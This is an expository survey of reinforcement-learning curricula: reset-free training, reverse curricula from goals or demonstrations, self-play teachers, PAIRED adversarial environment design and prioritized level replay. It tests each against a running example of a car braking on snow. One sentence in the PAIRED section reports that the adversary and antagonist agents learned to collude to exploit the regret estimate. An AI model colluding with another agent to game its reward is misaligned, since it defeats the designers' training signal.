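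*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared several such methods on six simulated tasks. Agents could go 100,000 to 400,000 steps without a reset, roughly a thousand times longer than in ordinary training. On most tasks, these agents did worse than agents with frequent resets when both began from the usual starting states. At inserting a peg, the best method with few resets succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with frequent resets.

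The researchers then tested the finished policies on one task, moving a mug around a table, from starts spread uniformly over the possible states.

| Training | Score from the usual starts | Drop with uniform starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 37.4% |
| Few resets, with a reset policy | 0.94 | 14.3% |
| Few resets, with a curriculum for practice | 0.98 | 2% |

If the drops are proportional, the scores from uniform starts come to about 0.50, 0.81 and 0.96.

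Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to where the agents spent their time. Frequent resets kept them near the usual starts and the goals. With few resets, the gripper drifted towards the corners of the table, so it had practised from many of the places where the uniform test began. The same drift can explain the failures on other tasks. In the peg task, for instance, the peg spent much of its time stuck around the box that held the goal, where the agent learned little about picking it up from the table.

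These results suggest that when an agent does learn a task with few resets, it may also learn to do it from more starting states. They don't establish a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. The robustness test covered only the mug task, where the agents with few resets also scored higher from the usual starts (with five runs each, chance could account for the gap between 0.80 and 0.94). On the tasks where these agents scored worse, nobody reported a test from uniform starts.

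### Preparing for unreachable starts

Taking random actions in an environment adds only reachable states to training, which should help an agent that later starts in one of those states. It is less clear why 50 random opening actions helped the Amidar agent on edited boards, which no sequence of actions could have produced.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) distinguish reachable from unreachable states in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading there from the training starts. An agent that begins in the reachable set can't leave it, so a policy that is optimal everywhere in the set is also optimal from any reachable test start. Practice in states that don't affect the training score can therefore improve performance when a test starts in one of them.

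The experiment used a small grid of four rooms. Each starting state fixed the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent, as well as the direction the agent faced. The researchers trained agents on 40 starting states and varied how long each agent kept taking random actions. The amount of exploration hardly affected the training score, but agents that explored for longer did better from new starting states. This held for reachable states, where only the agent's position and direction changed, and for unreachable ones, where the doorways changed.

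Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, suggest a reason. In their illustrative environment, an agent has to move to the centre of a cross from the end of one of its four arms. It trains from four starts, one on each arm, each with a different background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action. For example, the agent should always move down when the background is blue. An agent trained with PPO solved all four and then failed when the background was a new colour. But an agent can also move between the ends of the arms, so if it explores during training, it sees every colour at every position, and the colour no longer predicts the right action. Agents that had trained this way succeeded with new colours.

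In their method, the agent begins each training episode by purely exploring, ignoring the task's reward. It explores for a random number of steps, up to a maximum, and the state it reaches becomes the starting state. This widens the distribution of starting states without requiring a simulator that can place the agent anywhere. The random openings in Amidar were a simple form of this method.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, compared this method with agents that explored heavily throughout each episode. Those agents visited more of the four-room environment but did worse from unreachable starts, and their value estimates were less accurate. This is probably because an exploring agent often takes an action once and never follows it up, so it learns little about the reward that good play from there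 would earn. When the explored state becomes a new start instead, the agent plays on from it and learns more about that reward. The researchers note that they have not fully isolated this effect. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place, although the method did improve results in a first-person three-dimensional maze.

In all these experiments, the unreachable test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels. The arrangement of doorways was new to the agent, but it had seen up to 200 others like it. The equivalent for the car is a new combination of grip and speed from the usual ranges. The results are much weaker evidence about how an agent trained only on grips of 0.5 and above would drive on snow. The explanation based on background colour also applies less well to snow. Varied practice taught those agents to ignore a feature that didn't affect the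 right action, but an agent that ignores grip will brake too late on snow.

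## Training backwards from the goal

A wide range of starting states is little use to an agent that never earns a reward from most of them. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to lower a ring onto a tight-fitting peg, with a reward of 1 if the ring reached the bottom and 0 otherwise. The starts were spread over all the positions the arm could reach within 40 cm of the goal. After training, it succeeded about 10% of the time. On a second task, inserting a key into a lock and turning it, the arm succeeded about 2% of the time. The successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was close to its final position. From further away, the arm almost never found the whole sequence of movements by chance, so it had nothing to learn from.

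A designer could instead reward the arm for bringing the ring closer to the base of the peg, but the arm may then learn to put the ring down beside the peg. A *reverse curriculum* keeps the simple reward and changes the starts. Training begins next to the goal, and the starts move farther away as the agent improves. Kakade and Langford's evenly spread restarts would not be enough here, because most of them would be too far from the goal to help.

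### One round, step by step

Florensa and colleagues' method keeps a list of useful starting states. At first, the list contains only a goal state, such as the ring at the bottom of the peg. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program puts the arm in a state from the list and takes 50 random actions. It repeats this, sometimes setting out from states that earlier walks found, until it has collected 10,000 states. It picks 200 of them at random.
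2. It adds 100 starts that were useful in earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle them.
3. The agent trains from these 300 starts, each equally likely.
4. The program keeps the starts from which the agent reached the goal between 10% and 90% of the time. These become the list for the next round.

If the agent succeeds from a start more than 90% of the time, it has little left to learn there, and if it succeeds less than 10% of the time, it gets almost no reward to learn from. The walks use random actions because randomly changing the joint angles could easily put the arm inside the peg, whereas any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible.

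The success rates are estimated from the training episodes, which avoids running extra episodes but makes the estimates rough. Each round contains 250,000 steps, and an episode can last up to 500. If most episodes run to the limit, a round has about 500 episodes for 300 starts, or fewer than two per start. Florensa and colleagues found these estimates good enough for choosing starts.

The method relies on three assumptions:

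- The program can reset the agent to any state it likes.
- The designer can supply at least one state in which the task is complete.
- Random actions can lead from the goal to every start that matters, and from every such start to the goal.

Given the third assumption, the walks will eventually reach all the target starts.

### The maze, the ring and the key

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on the ring and key tasks and on two mazes, one for a simple moving point and one for a four-legged robot. It beat uniform starts on all four. With uniform starts, the four-legged robot learned more slowly, and the moving point sometimes learned to approach the goal from one side only. The few lucky successes early in training could all come from the same side, and the policy then headed in that direction wherever it started. On the ring and key tasks, the reverse curriculum taught the arm to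 succeed from a wide range of distant starts, which uniform starts never did.

To test how much selecting useful starts helped, the researchers also ran a version in which the random walks began from every start in the previous round, regardless of how well the agent had done there. This version still beat uniform training but learned more slowly than the full method. In the point maze, it was feasible to measure success rates everywhere and train only from states with rates of 10–90%. This worked better than the full method but took orders of magnitude more resources.

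### Starts from a demonstration

If someone has already completed the task, an agent can train backwards from the end of a recording. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, did this for an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, they recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points. The agent began training near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of its episodes matched the demonstrator's score from that point on, they moved the start back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

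They explain the saving with a cliff walk of N steps, where one of the two actions at each step leads to a fall. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to get across once. An agent that works backwards has only one new step to learn at a time, so the total number of steps it needs grows with N². Ignoring constant factors, a 30-step walk takes roughly a billion steps at random, compared with 900 working backwards.

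The trained agent scored 74,500, more than its demonstrator and more than any earlier published result. Its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, and to 8,400 when one action in a hundred was random. Similar disturbances also lowered human players' scores, though by less. The agent could cope with some variation, since a short random wait at the start of the game hardly affected its score, but small errors along the way took it to states it had not practised. The walker that could not get up after a push had a similar problem.

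In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method that moves the starts back on a fixed timetable. They also give an example of how little a single demonstration covers, in which a task starts at a random leaf of a binary tree and the agent has to climb to the root. A tree with ten levels of branching has 2,047 nodes, and one demonstration passes through 11 of them. The agent gets no practice in the half of the tree on the other side of the root.

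Their experiments suggest that the backward order matters less on easy tasks. On 100 mazes, agents that started at random points along a demonstration came within five steps of the shortest route in 91 to 98% of cases, compared with 94 to 100% for agents trained backwards. Florensa and colleagues' method, which used no demonstrations, reached 51 to 77%. In Pommerman, a four-player game with bombs, training backwards succeeded where starting at random points along the demonstration failed. After training on recordings from 100 maps, the agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new maps, with success rates ranging from 18% to 85% depending on the map.

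More recent methods use the reverse curriculum as a first phase. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) uses it to train a policy that works from a narrow set of starts, then uses a forward curriculum to add harder starts from the full task. *DiscoDemo* (2026) works back along 20 robot demonstrations in parallel, moving the starting point in each one back when nine of the last ten episodes from the current point succeed. Once the agent has solved half of the demonstrations from their beginning, all training switches to the task's own distribution of starts.

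### Starts from the agent's own past

An agent can also restart from states it has visited before, without a demonstration or a known goal state. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) chose these states in three ways: picking recent states at random, favouring states where the outcome had differed most from the agent's prediction, or taking states from the agent's most rewarding episodes. About 10% of training experience came from the restarts, and the rest from the usual starts.

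The gains were largest on the hardest tasks. In one, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a target area. The researchers counted only runs in which the arm hit the target by luck early in training, about one run in ten. With restarts from the arm's best episodes, all 42 runs learned to hit the target a little under half the time, whereas 80% of the runs without restarts learned nothing useful. Restarts therefore helped the agent learn from a rare success, but the agent still had to hit the target by luck first.

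Tavakoli and colleagues describe a related method, Go-Explore, which reached record scores on the Atari games where exploration is hardest. It stores the states it has visited, returns to promising ones and explores from there until it finds a complete solution. A policy then learns to imitate that solution.

Past states can be poor starting points when one mistake ends the task. In *R×R*, Khandate, Saidi and colleagues (2024) trained a robot hand to turn objects held only by the fingertips, where a random action can easily cause a drop. Restarting from randomly chosen past states failed even with a ball or a cube. A planning algorithm that searched for stable grasps before training provided much better starts, and only the methods that used them learned to turn L-shaped and U-shaped objects reliably.

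### Letting a second policy set the starts

In *asymmetric self-play*, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, one policy sets the starts for another. In the version that Florensa and colleagues tested, a policy called Alice begins at the goal, moves away and stops. A policy called Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return to the goal. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Alice's reward is

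max(0, t_B − t_A).

Alice gets the most reward by stopping at the nearest place from which Bob can't yet find the way back. In theory, the starting states then move outwards as fast as Bob learns.

In the point maze, Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starts. Florensa and colleagues give two reasons. Alice drew each movement from a single bell curve, so it tended to settle on one direction and ignore equally good places elsewhere. Bob could also learn faster than Alice. Once Bob could return from every place Alice proposed faster than Alice had reached it, Alice's reward was zero everywhere it went, so it had nothing to learn from.

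They reproduced the second problem with an artificial Bob that could return to the goal from anywhere within a set distance. After ten rounds, Alice reliably stopped just beyond that distance. They then increased the distance, and Alice kept stopping in the same area, although it no longer earned any reward there. This evidence comes from the developers of a competing method, but they note that Sukhbaatar and colleagues had also seen Alice get stuck, even with a small set of discrete actions. Because the teacher also has to learn, it can fail, and the learner then stops getting useful starting states.

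### Removing one kind of start at a time

*A Balanced Data Diet* (October 2026) tested how much a simulated arm depends on starts near the goal. The arm had to put a 16 mm rod into a hole. As in Yin and colleagues' work, the designers prepared a large collection of starts in advance, here 32,768. In *near-goal* starts, the rod was in the hole or just above it. In *stable-grasp* starts, the gripper was around the rod, higher above the hole. In *reaching* starts, the rod could be anywhere in the workspace, and the arm might have to fetch it. During training, the program chose starts with a middling success rate more often, a method related to the learnability scores discussed later, but it never ruled any starts out.

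The researchers then repeated the training with one kind of start missing. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Training starts | Tested from near-goal starts | Tested from stable-grasp starts | Tested from reaching starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three kinds | 100% | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| No near-goal starts | Not reported | 0% | 0% |
| No stable-grasp starts | 81.3% | Not reported | 63.8% |
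| No reaching starts | 100% | 99.4% | Not reported |

Without near-goal starts, the arm never learned the task, which fits the reasoning behind reverse curricula. Removing stable-grasp starts reduced performance less, and most of that drop came from one of the three runs, which collapsed; the other two did well.

Removing reaching starts seems to make no difference, but the arm was tested only from the two kinds of start it had practised. The experiment doesn't show whether it could still pick up a rod from the board, which it would have practised only after dropping one. It could have a success rate of 99.4% in these tests and still fail every time at picking up a rod from the board. Someone who wants the robot to work from anywhere on the table most needs the success rate for that part of the task.

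### Starts that random walks from the goal miss

Florensa and colleagues assume that random actions connect the goal and the starts. This assumption fails wherever an action can't be undone. If the goal is a fried egg in a pan, no sequence of actions leads from there back to the whole egg, where the task begins. Resnick and colleagues raise this objection for robots that handle breakable objects.

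Demonstrations can help because they include the states before an irreversible step. In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) took starting states from 1,000 demonstrations instead of random walks, in a grid world where agents follow written instructions. They did this mainly because random walks kept returning to the goal. But if an agent can unlock a door and cannot lock it again, only the demonstrations will provide starts with the door locked. The agent trained from demonstrations solved three levels with locked doors that ordinary training never solved. It did no better than ordinary training on large levels, where demonstrations typically took dozens of steps.

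Momentum can also make a task hard to reverse. In *BaRC*, Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018) used a simulated car that had to reach a point while moving in a given direction. They tested it from rest at 100 positions behind that point. Random walks from the goal run forward in time, so a car that is already moving tends to roll past the goal, away from the test starts. Florensa and colleagues' method solved between 20% and 40% of the starts and hardly improved after the first 40 rounds.

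Ivanovic and colleagues instead used a simple physical model to calculate which states could lead to the goal within a short time. They drew starting states from that set and expanded it backwards. All five runs solved more than 95% of the test starts in under thirty rounds. On a simulated drone, the random-walk method never learned to avoid collisions, while theirs learned to reach the goal every time. Each round took two to three times as long as ordinary training, and the method needs a rough model of the physics.

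Random walks can also enter states the agent can't get back from, such as a car in a ditch. The agent never reaches the goal from these states, so the 10% threshold removes them as starts, which does no harm if success is impossible. But the threshold also removes starts from which the agent could succeed and hasn't yet learned how, and these return only if a later walk passes through them.

Khandate and colleagues filter out such states on purpose. Their planner keeps a grasp only if the object is still in the hand after two seconds without a new command to the fingers. This excludes grasps that are already lost and grasps that a quick movement would save. The hand can still get some practice saving a grasp when the object slips during an episode, and the researchers added small random pushes before moving the policies to a real hand.

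Suppose the goal for the car on the bend is to be past the bend and still in lane. No action changes the road's grip, so random walks from a goal state on a dry road give only dry starts. To get starts on snow, the designer would need to add a goal state on snow. Even then, a walk would have to get back to the near side of the bend and pick up speed. On a grip of 0.2, reaching 20 m/s takes about ten seconds and 102 metres of full acceleration, which random use of the pedals almost never produces. The car can still recover from a start at that speed, and the calculation that Ivanovic and colleagues use could find that start, provided the model included the grip of snow.

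### Testing with the same random walks

A test can reveal such gaps only if its starting states come from a different source than the training states. Florensa and colleagues did this for the point maze by listing every possible position and sampling evenly from the list. They could not easily do the same for the arm, because most random joint angles would place part of it inside another object. They therefore used the training procedure to generate the arm's test states too, but with longer random walks from the goal and many more states collected. This gave 39,530 starting states for the ring and 544,575 for the key. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of its starting states, and the key was already somewhere in the keyhole in 22% of its own.

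They also set every starting velocity to zero, so neither training nor testing included a start in which the arm was already swinging. The measured success rate would be the same whether or not the arm could handle such a start. Failures from positions that the walks could not reach would also go unnoticed.

The restriction on positions probably mattered little in these two tasks. The state consists of the arm's joint angles and velocities, so there is nothing to break or drop, and an arm can usually retrace a slow movement. The missing velocities are a more definite gap. Florensa and colleagues say velocities would be fairly simple to add, but defer them to later work. The same test procedure would leave much more untested in a task with fragile objects or a moving vehicle.

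They could fairly reply that they designed the method for learning speed, not for safety. They define the problem as finding, at each stage of training, the starts from which the agent will learn fastest, and they measure progress on a target set of starts near the goal. The method worked by that standard, and it would be unfair to fault it for states outside the task. But they also argue that training from many starts would make an agent more robust, because it could recover after straying from its intended path. The test with the arm supports that claim only for starts at rest that random movements can produce.

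A designer can use a reverse curriculum to speed up learning and still cover more starts later. *DiscoDemo* already drops its curriculum once the agent has solved half the demonstrations, and later starts can come from any distribution the simulator allows. For the car, someone would have to add the start at 20 m/s on snow deliberately, because a careful driver's demonstration is no more likely than a random walk to contain it.

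## Letting an adversary choose the training levels

A designer who overlooks fast starts on snow won't add them by hand, but a program that searches for levels the car handles badly might find them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general framework for such searches. In *unsupervised environment design*, the designer builds an environment and leaves some parameters open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the grip and starting speed for the car. A teacher sets those parameters to make each level, and the learner trains on it. The designer has to decide what can vary, but not how often each value comes up.

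A teacher is a function that takes the learner's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the distribution does not depend on the policy. The open parameters can also change within an episode, as when a teacher pushes on a robot's joints at every step.

Decision theorists have long studied the similar problem of how to choose an action when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Dennis and colleagues match three kinds of teacher to three classic answers. Drawing levels uniformly at random corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Choosing the level with the lowest return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which is to judge an action by its worst outcome. Choosing the level with the highest regret corresponds to Leonard Savage's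 minimax regret rule, which is to judge an action by how far it can fall short of the best one available.

### Three teachers and two drivers

Suppose the car can't sense grip, so it has to drive the same way on every road. Training will settle on either policy A, which drives fast, or policy B, which drives cautiously. There are three levels, and a crash is unavoidable on one of them.

| Level | Best achievable return | Return of A | Return of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
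| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry road | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Icy road | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Unavoidable crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a random teacher picks the dry road 90% of the time and each of the other levels 5% of the time, A averages 0.91 and B averages 0.755, so training favours A. If the teacher picked ice often enough, training would favour the cautious policy instead, as with early and late braking.

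A return-minimising teacher picks the crash, where both policies earn 0, so the car spends every episode on a level where there is nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated one-legged hopper. The teacher could apply forces to the robot's joints, at first with a tenth of the robot's own strength and with its full strength after 300 rounds of training. From then on, the return-minimising teacher kept the robot's reward at zero.

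A regret-maximising teacher gains nothing from the crash, because no policy could have done better there. It picks ice against either policy. A's largest regret is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, so minimax regret favours B, however common ice is. But if 90% of roads are dry and the returns reflect how bad a crash is, A is the better driver on average. Dennis and colleagues accept that their approach may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test conditions.

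They also prove that, under certain conditions, a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Every return must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of returns within either group. A single policy must also be able to succeed on all the solvable levels. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap on every level. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret rules it out.

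The reward has to value arriving much more than arriving quickly, or minimax regret can favor a car that crashes. Suppose a slow car arrives on every road and earns 0.5, while a fast car earns 1 on dry roads but crashes on ice and earns 0.1. If the best possible return is 1 on dry roads and 0.5 on ice, the slow car's largest regret is 0.5 and the fast car's is 0.4. Minimax regret selects the fast car because its largest regret is smaller, even though it crashes on ice.

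Training on a fixed mix of levels can miss a reliable policy, whatever the mix. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a reliable policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five specialists each score 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. For any mix of levels, at least one specialist averages 80 or more, which beats the reliable policy's 75. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each specialist. This result doesn't hold if policies can be random. An agent that chose a specialist at random before each episode, with equal probability, would average 80 on every level. Its largest regret would be 20, although it would fail one time in five.

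### How PAIRED works

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is unknown for most levels. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner, in an algorithm called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It trains three neural networks. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants, the *antagonist* is another agent with the same task, and the *adversary* builds the levels. Each round goes as follows:

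1. The adversary sets the open parameters to make a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The adversary earns the most from levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. It earns nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail, and little from a level that both solve. If the task gives a bonus for finishing quickly, the antagonist earns more on easier levels, so the adversary does best by building the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels to keep earning reward, which produces a curriculum.

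Comparing one agent's best attempt with the other's average can overstate regret. Suppose every policy succeeds on some level half the time, purely by chance. With four attempts each, the estimated regret averages about 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and if the adversary and the antagonist also could not do better by changing theirs together. These two then count as one player that picks a level and drives it as well as anyone could, so its score is the protagonist's true regret. Whatever this player gains, the protagonist loses. In such a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy minimizes the loss against the strongest opponent, which here is the largest regret.

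The three levels in the table show why the adversary and the antagonist have to coordinate. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both drive like policy A and the adversary builds only dry roads, where both earn 1 and can't do better. The adversary would gain nothing by switching to ice, where both would earn 0.2, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning to drive on ice, because it never encounters any. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist has a regret of 0.8 on ice. If the adversary and antagonist don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, so the protagonist may still drive badly on ice if the antagonist does.

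*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applied PAIRED to web pages, warns that training several agents with gradient methods often fails to converge. It adds that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't keep teaching the protagonist.

Even with a good antagonist, the regret estimate can be wrong on the levels that matter most. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. If neither agent has learned to fetch the key, both fail, and PAIRED estimates the same regret as for an unsolvable maze. Likewise, if neither driver has learned to brake at once from 20 m/s on snow, the adversary gets no reward for choosing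 that start.

The adversary and the antagonist earn the same reward, so they can also exploit the estimate together. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes how the two learned to collude.

Even if the agents reach the right equilibrium and regret is measured exactly, the theorem limits only the largest regret on any level. If one level keeps that regret high whatever the agent does, the agent may stop improving on the others.

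### From mazes to walking robots

Dennis and colleagues first tested PAIRED on mazes in which the agent could see only a small area around it. The adversary placed the agent, then the goal, and then the walls one at a time, so it chose the starting position as well as the layout. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents either on mazes with randomly placed walls or with a return-minimising adversary. They then tested all the agents on human-designed mazes, with 50 attempts per method on each maze.

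| Teacher | Success in the "Labyrinth" | Success in the "Maze" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Return-minimising | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

The adversary's mazes grew more complex during training, and parts of them looked like the corridors of the test mazes. Random placement hardly ever produces such corridors. The random teacher did well on simpler tests, such as an empty room, so PAIRED's advantage was mainly on hard layouts.

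Later researchers found PAIRED difficult to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to the adversary's task. In the paper's maze environment, the adversary has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives a single number as feedback, and that number also depends on two agents that keep changing. The adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs. In one version of the environment, its mazes became emptier during training.

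Their second example is a racing game in which the adversary draws the track by placing 12 points. Early tracks were too hard for the protagonist, and it never caught up with the antagonist. The antagonist kept doing well even after the tracks became simple, so the estimated regret stayed high and the adversary had no incentive to try anything else. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both agents had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm. An agent therefore can't necessarily learn from a level with high regret.

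Mediratta and colleagues tried several fixes. An *entropy bonus* rewards the networks for varied choices, which should stop the adversary from settling on a few designs too early. *Behavioural cloning* trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist so that it can catch up. The table shows average success rates on twelve test mazes after training on levels with up to 25 walls. Robust PLR, in the last row, trains on randomly generated levels that it stored because their estimated regret was high.

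| Training method | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with an entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The best repair depended on the environment. In the racing game, PAIRED outperformed Robust PLR once each agent imitated the other and all the networks had an entropy bonus. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. The researchers also replaced the adversary's network with a program that randomly edits levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. This improved on PAIRED in a walking task, but an existing method that edited levels in the same way and scored them differently did better still.

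Mead and colleagues had the adversary create each part of a maze only when the learner was about to see it, so the adversary could receive feedback on that part rather than one number for the whole maze. Combined with a new estimate of regret, this method matched or beat the replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones, where random levels seldom contain the difficult cases.

The repairs from 2023 have not worked reliably for walking robots. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, agents trained with PAIRED crossed 28.9% of random test terrains. Agents trained on uniformly random levels crossed 34.9%, those trained with Robust PLR crossed 45.9%, and those trained on random levels made easier crossed 61.6%. Having the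 protagonist imitate the antagonist changed PAIRED's result by at most 1.3 percentage points on any robot. When both agents imitated each other, the method scored highest on every test with one robot but scored 0.2% on another. All the versions of PAIRED took nearly twice as long to run as the other methods, because they also simulate the antagonist.

PAIRED looked better on types of terrain that none of the methods had trained on. There it beat uniformly random training levels on three of the five robots, including the Go1 (37.3% to 30.2%). But a simple rule with no adversary, which gives a robot harder terrain when it succeeds and easier terrain when it doesn't get far, reached 45.8% on the Go1.

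### A version with a convergence proof

None of these repairs ensures that training reaches the equilibrium in Dennis and colleagues' theorem. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem assumes the agents choose from a finite list of deterministic policies. PAIRED instead adjusts the weights of neural networks on both sides of the game, and general theory doesn't guarantee that such training will settle at an equilibrium.

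Their alternative replaces the level-building network with a fixed list of levels and a probability yᵢ for each one. The adversary adjusts these probabilities to maximise

Σ yᵢ · rᵢ + α · H(y),

while the agent tries to minimise the same quantity. Here rᵢ is the agent's regret on level i, and H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. The number α sets how much that spread counts. For any given policy there is exactly one best set of probabilities, with yᵢ proportional to e^(rᵢ/α), and gradient ascent can find it.

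With α = 0.2 and the three levels from the table, the adversary's best response to policy A puts 96% of training on ice. Against policy B it puts 55% on ice, 33% on the dry road and 12% on the unavoidable crash. The entropy term keeps the adversary from putting every episode on one level, but it also wastes some episodes on the unavoidable crash, where the car can't improve.

Monette and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, training will at some point reach a policy whose gradient is close to zero. This was the first convergence guarantee for unsupervised environment design, but it does not guarantee a minimax regret policy. A gradient close to zero means only that small changes to the policy would barely improve it. That was also true of a very poor policy on Agarwal and colleagues' chain.

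The proof also assumes a fixed, finite list of levels. In most experiments, the researchers kept replacing low-scoring levels with new random ones, because a fixed list can leave the agent with mostly useless levels. Their method did best on the hardest solvable mazes in an environment where a program could calculate the true regret. In a more difficult environment, it beat earlier methods only when the adversary maximised learnability, p(1−p), instead of regret, and the proof does not apply to that version.

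### What the designer still controls

Like any teacher, the adversary can choose only from the designer's levels. A car trained on grips of 0.5 and above can therefore have the smallest possible maximum regret over that range and still crash from every start on snow. In Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark, the teachers control eight features of the terrain, including slopes, stairs and gaps, but every robot starts on a flat disc in the middle, so none of the fourteen methods could start one halfway up a staircase.

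The rules for building levels matter too. *Watts* (Dharna, Summers and colleagues, 2022) reports that a PAIRED adversary that may leave objects out ends up with a blank level on which no agent earns any reward. A designer can prevent this by requiring the adversary to place a start and a goal, as Dennis and colleagues did.

Some newer systems let the teacher choose the task as well. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) pairs instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" with grid levels. Most random pairs are impossible, for instance because the level lacks the right object. The paper's best methods store pairs with high estimated regret and make small changes to them. Agents trained this way learned far more than agents trained on random pairs, but the designers still wrote the list of commands and objects used to make every task.

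Regret is also calculated from the designer's reward, so an adversary isn't trained to find harm that the reward ignores. If the reward counted only arrivals, for instance, the two driving agents that Zhu and colleagues compared would have about the same regret on wet roads, even though one had to brake harder than the other.

An adversary could find the fast start on snow only if the designer included a grip of 0.2 and a speed of 20 m/s in the allowed ranges and penalized crashes heavily. Building that start could then earn the adversary the most reward, even if it were a tiny fraction of the possible levels, provided the antagonist had learned to brake in time.

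## Replaying levels and scoring which ones to replay

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build useful levels, and it often fails. A program can instead generate levels at random, which takes little compute, and keep the ones that seem most useful for training. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to PLR. It works without control over the generator, as long as the same numbered seed always produces the same level.

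### How the replay works

At the start of each episode, the program decides whether to use a new level or an old one. In the Procgen experiments, the probability of replaying an old level equalled the share of the 200 training levels that the agent had already seen. The episode then goes as follows:

1. The program draws an unseen level at random, or picks a stored one by the rule below.
2. The agent plays the level, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.
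3. The program gives the level a score and records when the agent last played it.

Along with its policy, the agent learns V(s), an estimate of the return it will get from state s. The original scoring method averages the absolute error in this estimate over the episode.

The probability of replaying level i is

(1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i).

P_score(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. On Procgen, ρ and β were both 0.1, so P_score gave the second-ranked level about a thousandth of the weight of the first. Nearly nine in ten replays therefore went to whichever level ranked first at the time. The staleness term matters because each score reflects the agent as it was when it last played that level. The method improved on uniform sampling only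 when it used both terms.

The case for scoring levels by prediction error is that the error should be largest at the edge of the agent's ability, where its results keep changing. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent fails every time and learns to predict failure, so the error is small. The level gets little priority until the agent learns something useful for it by practicing on other levels.

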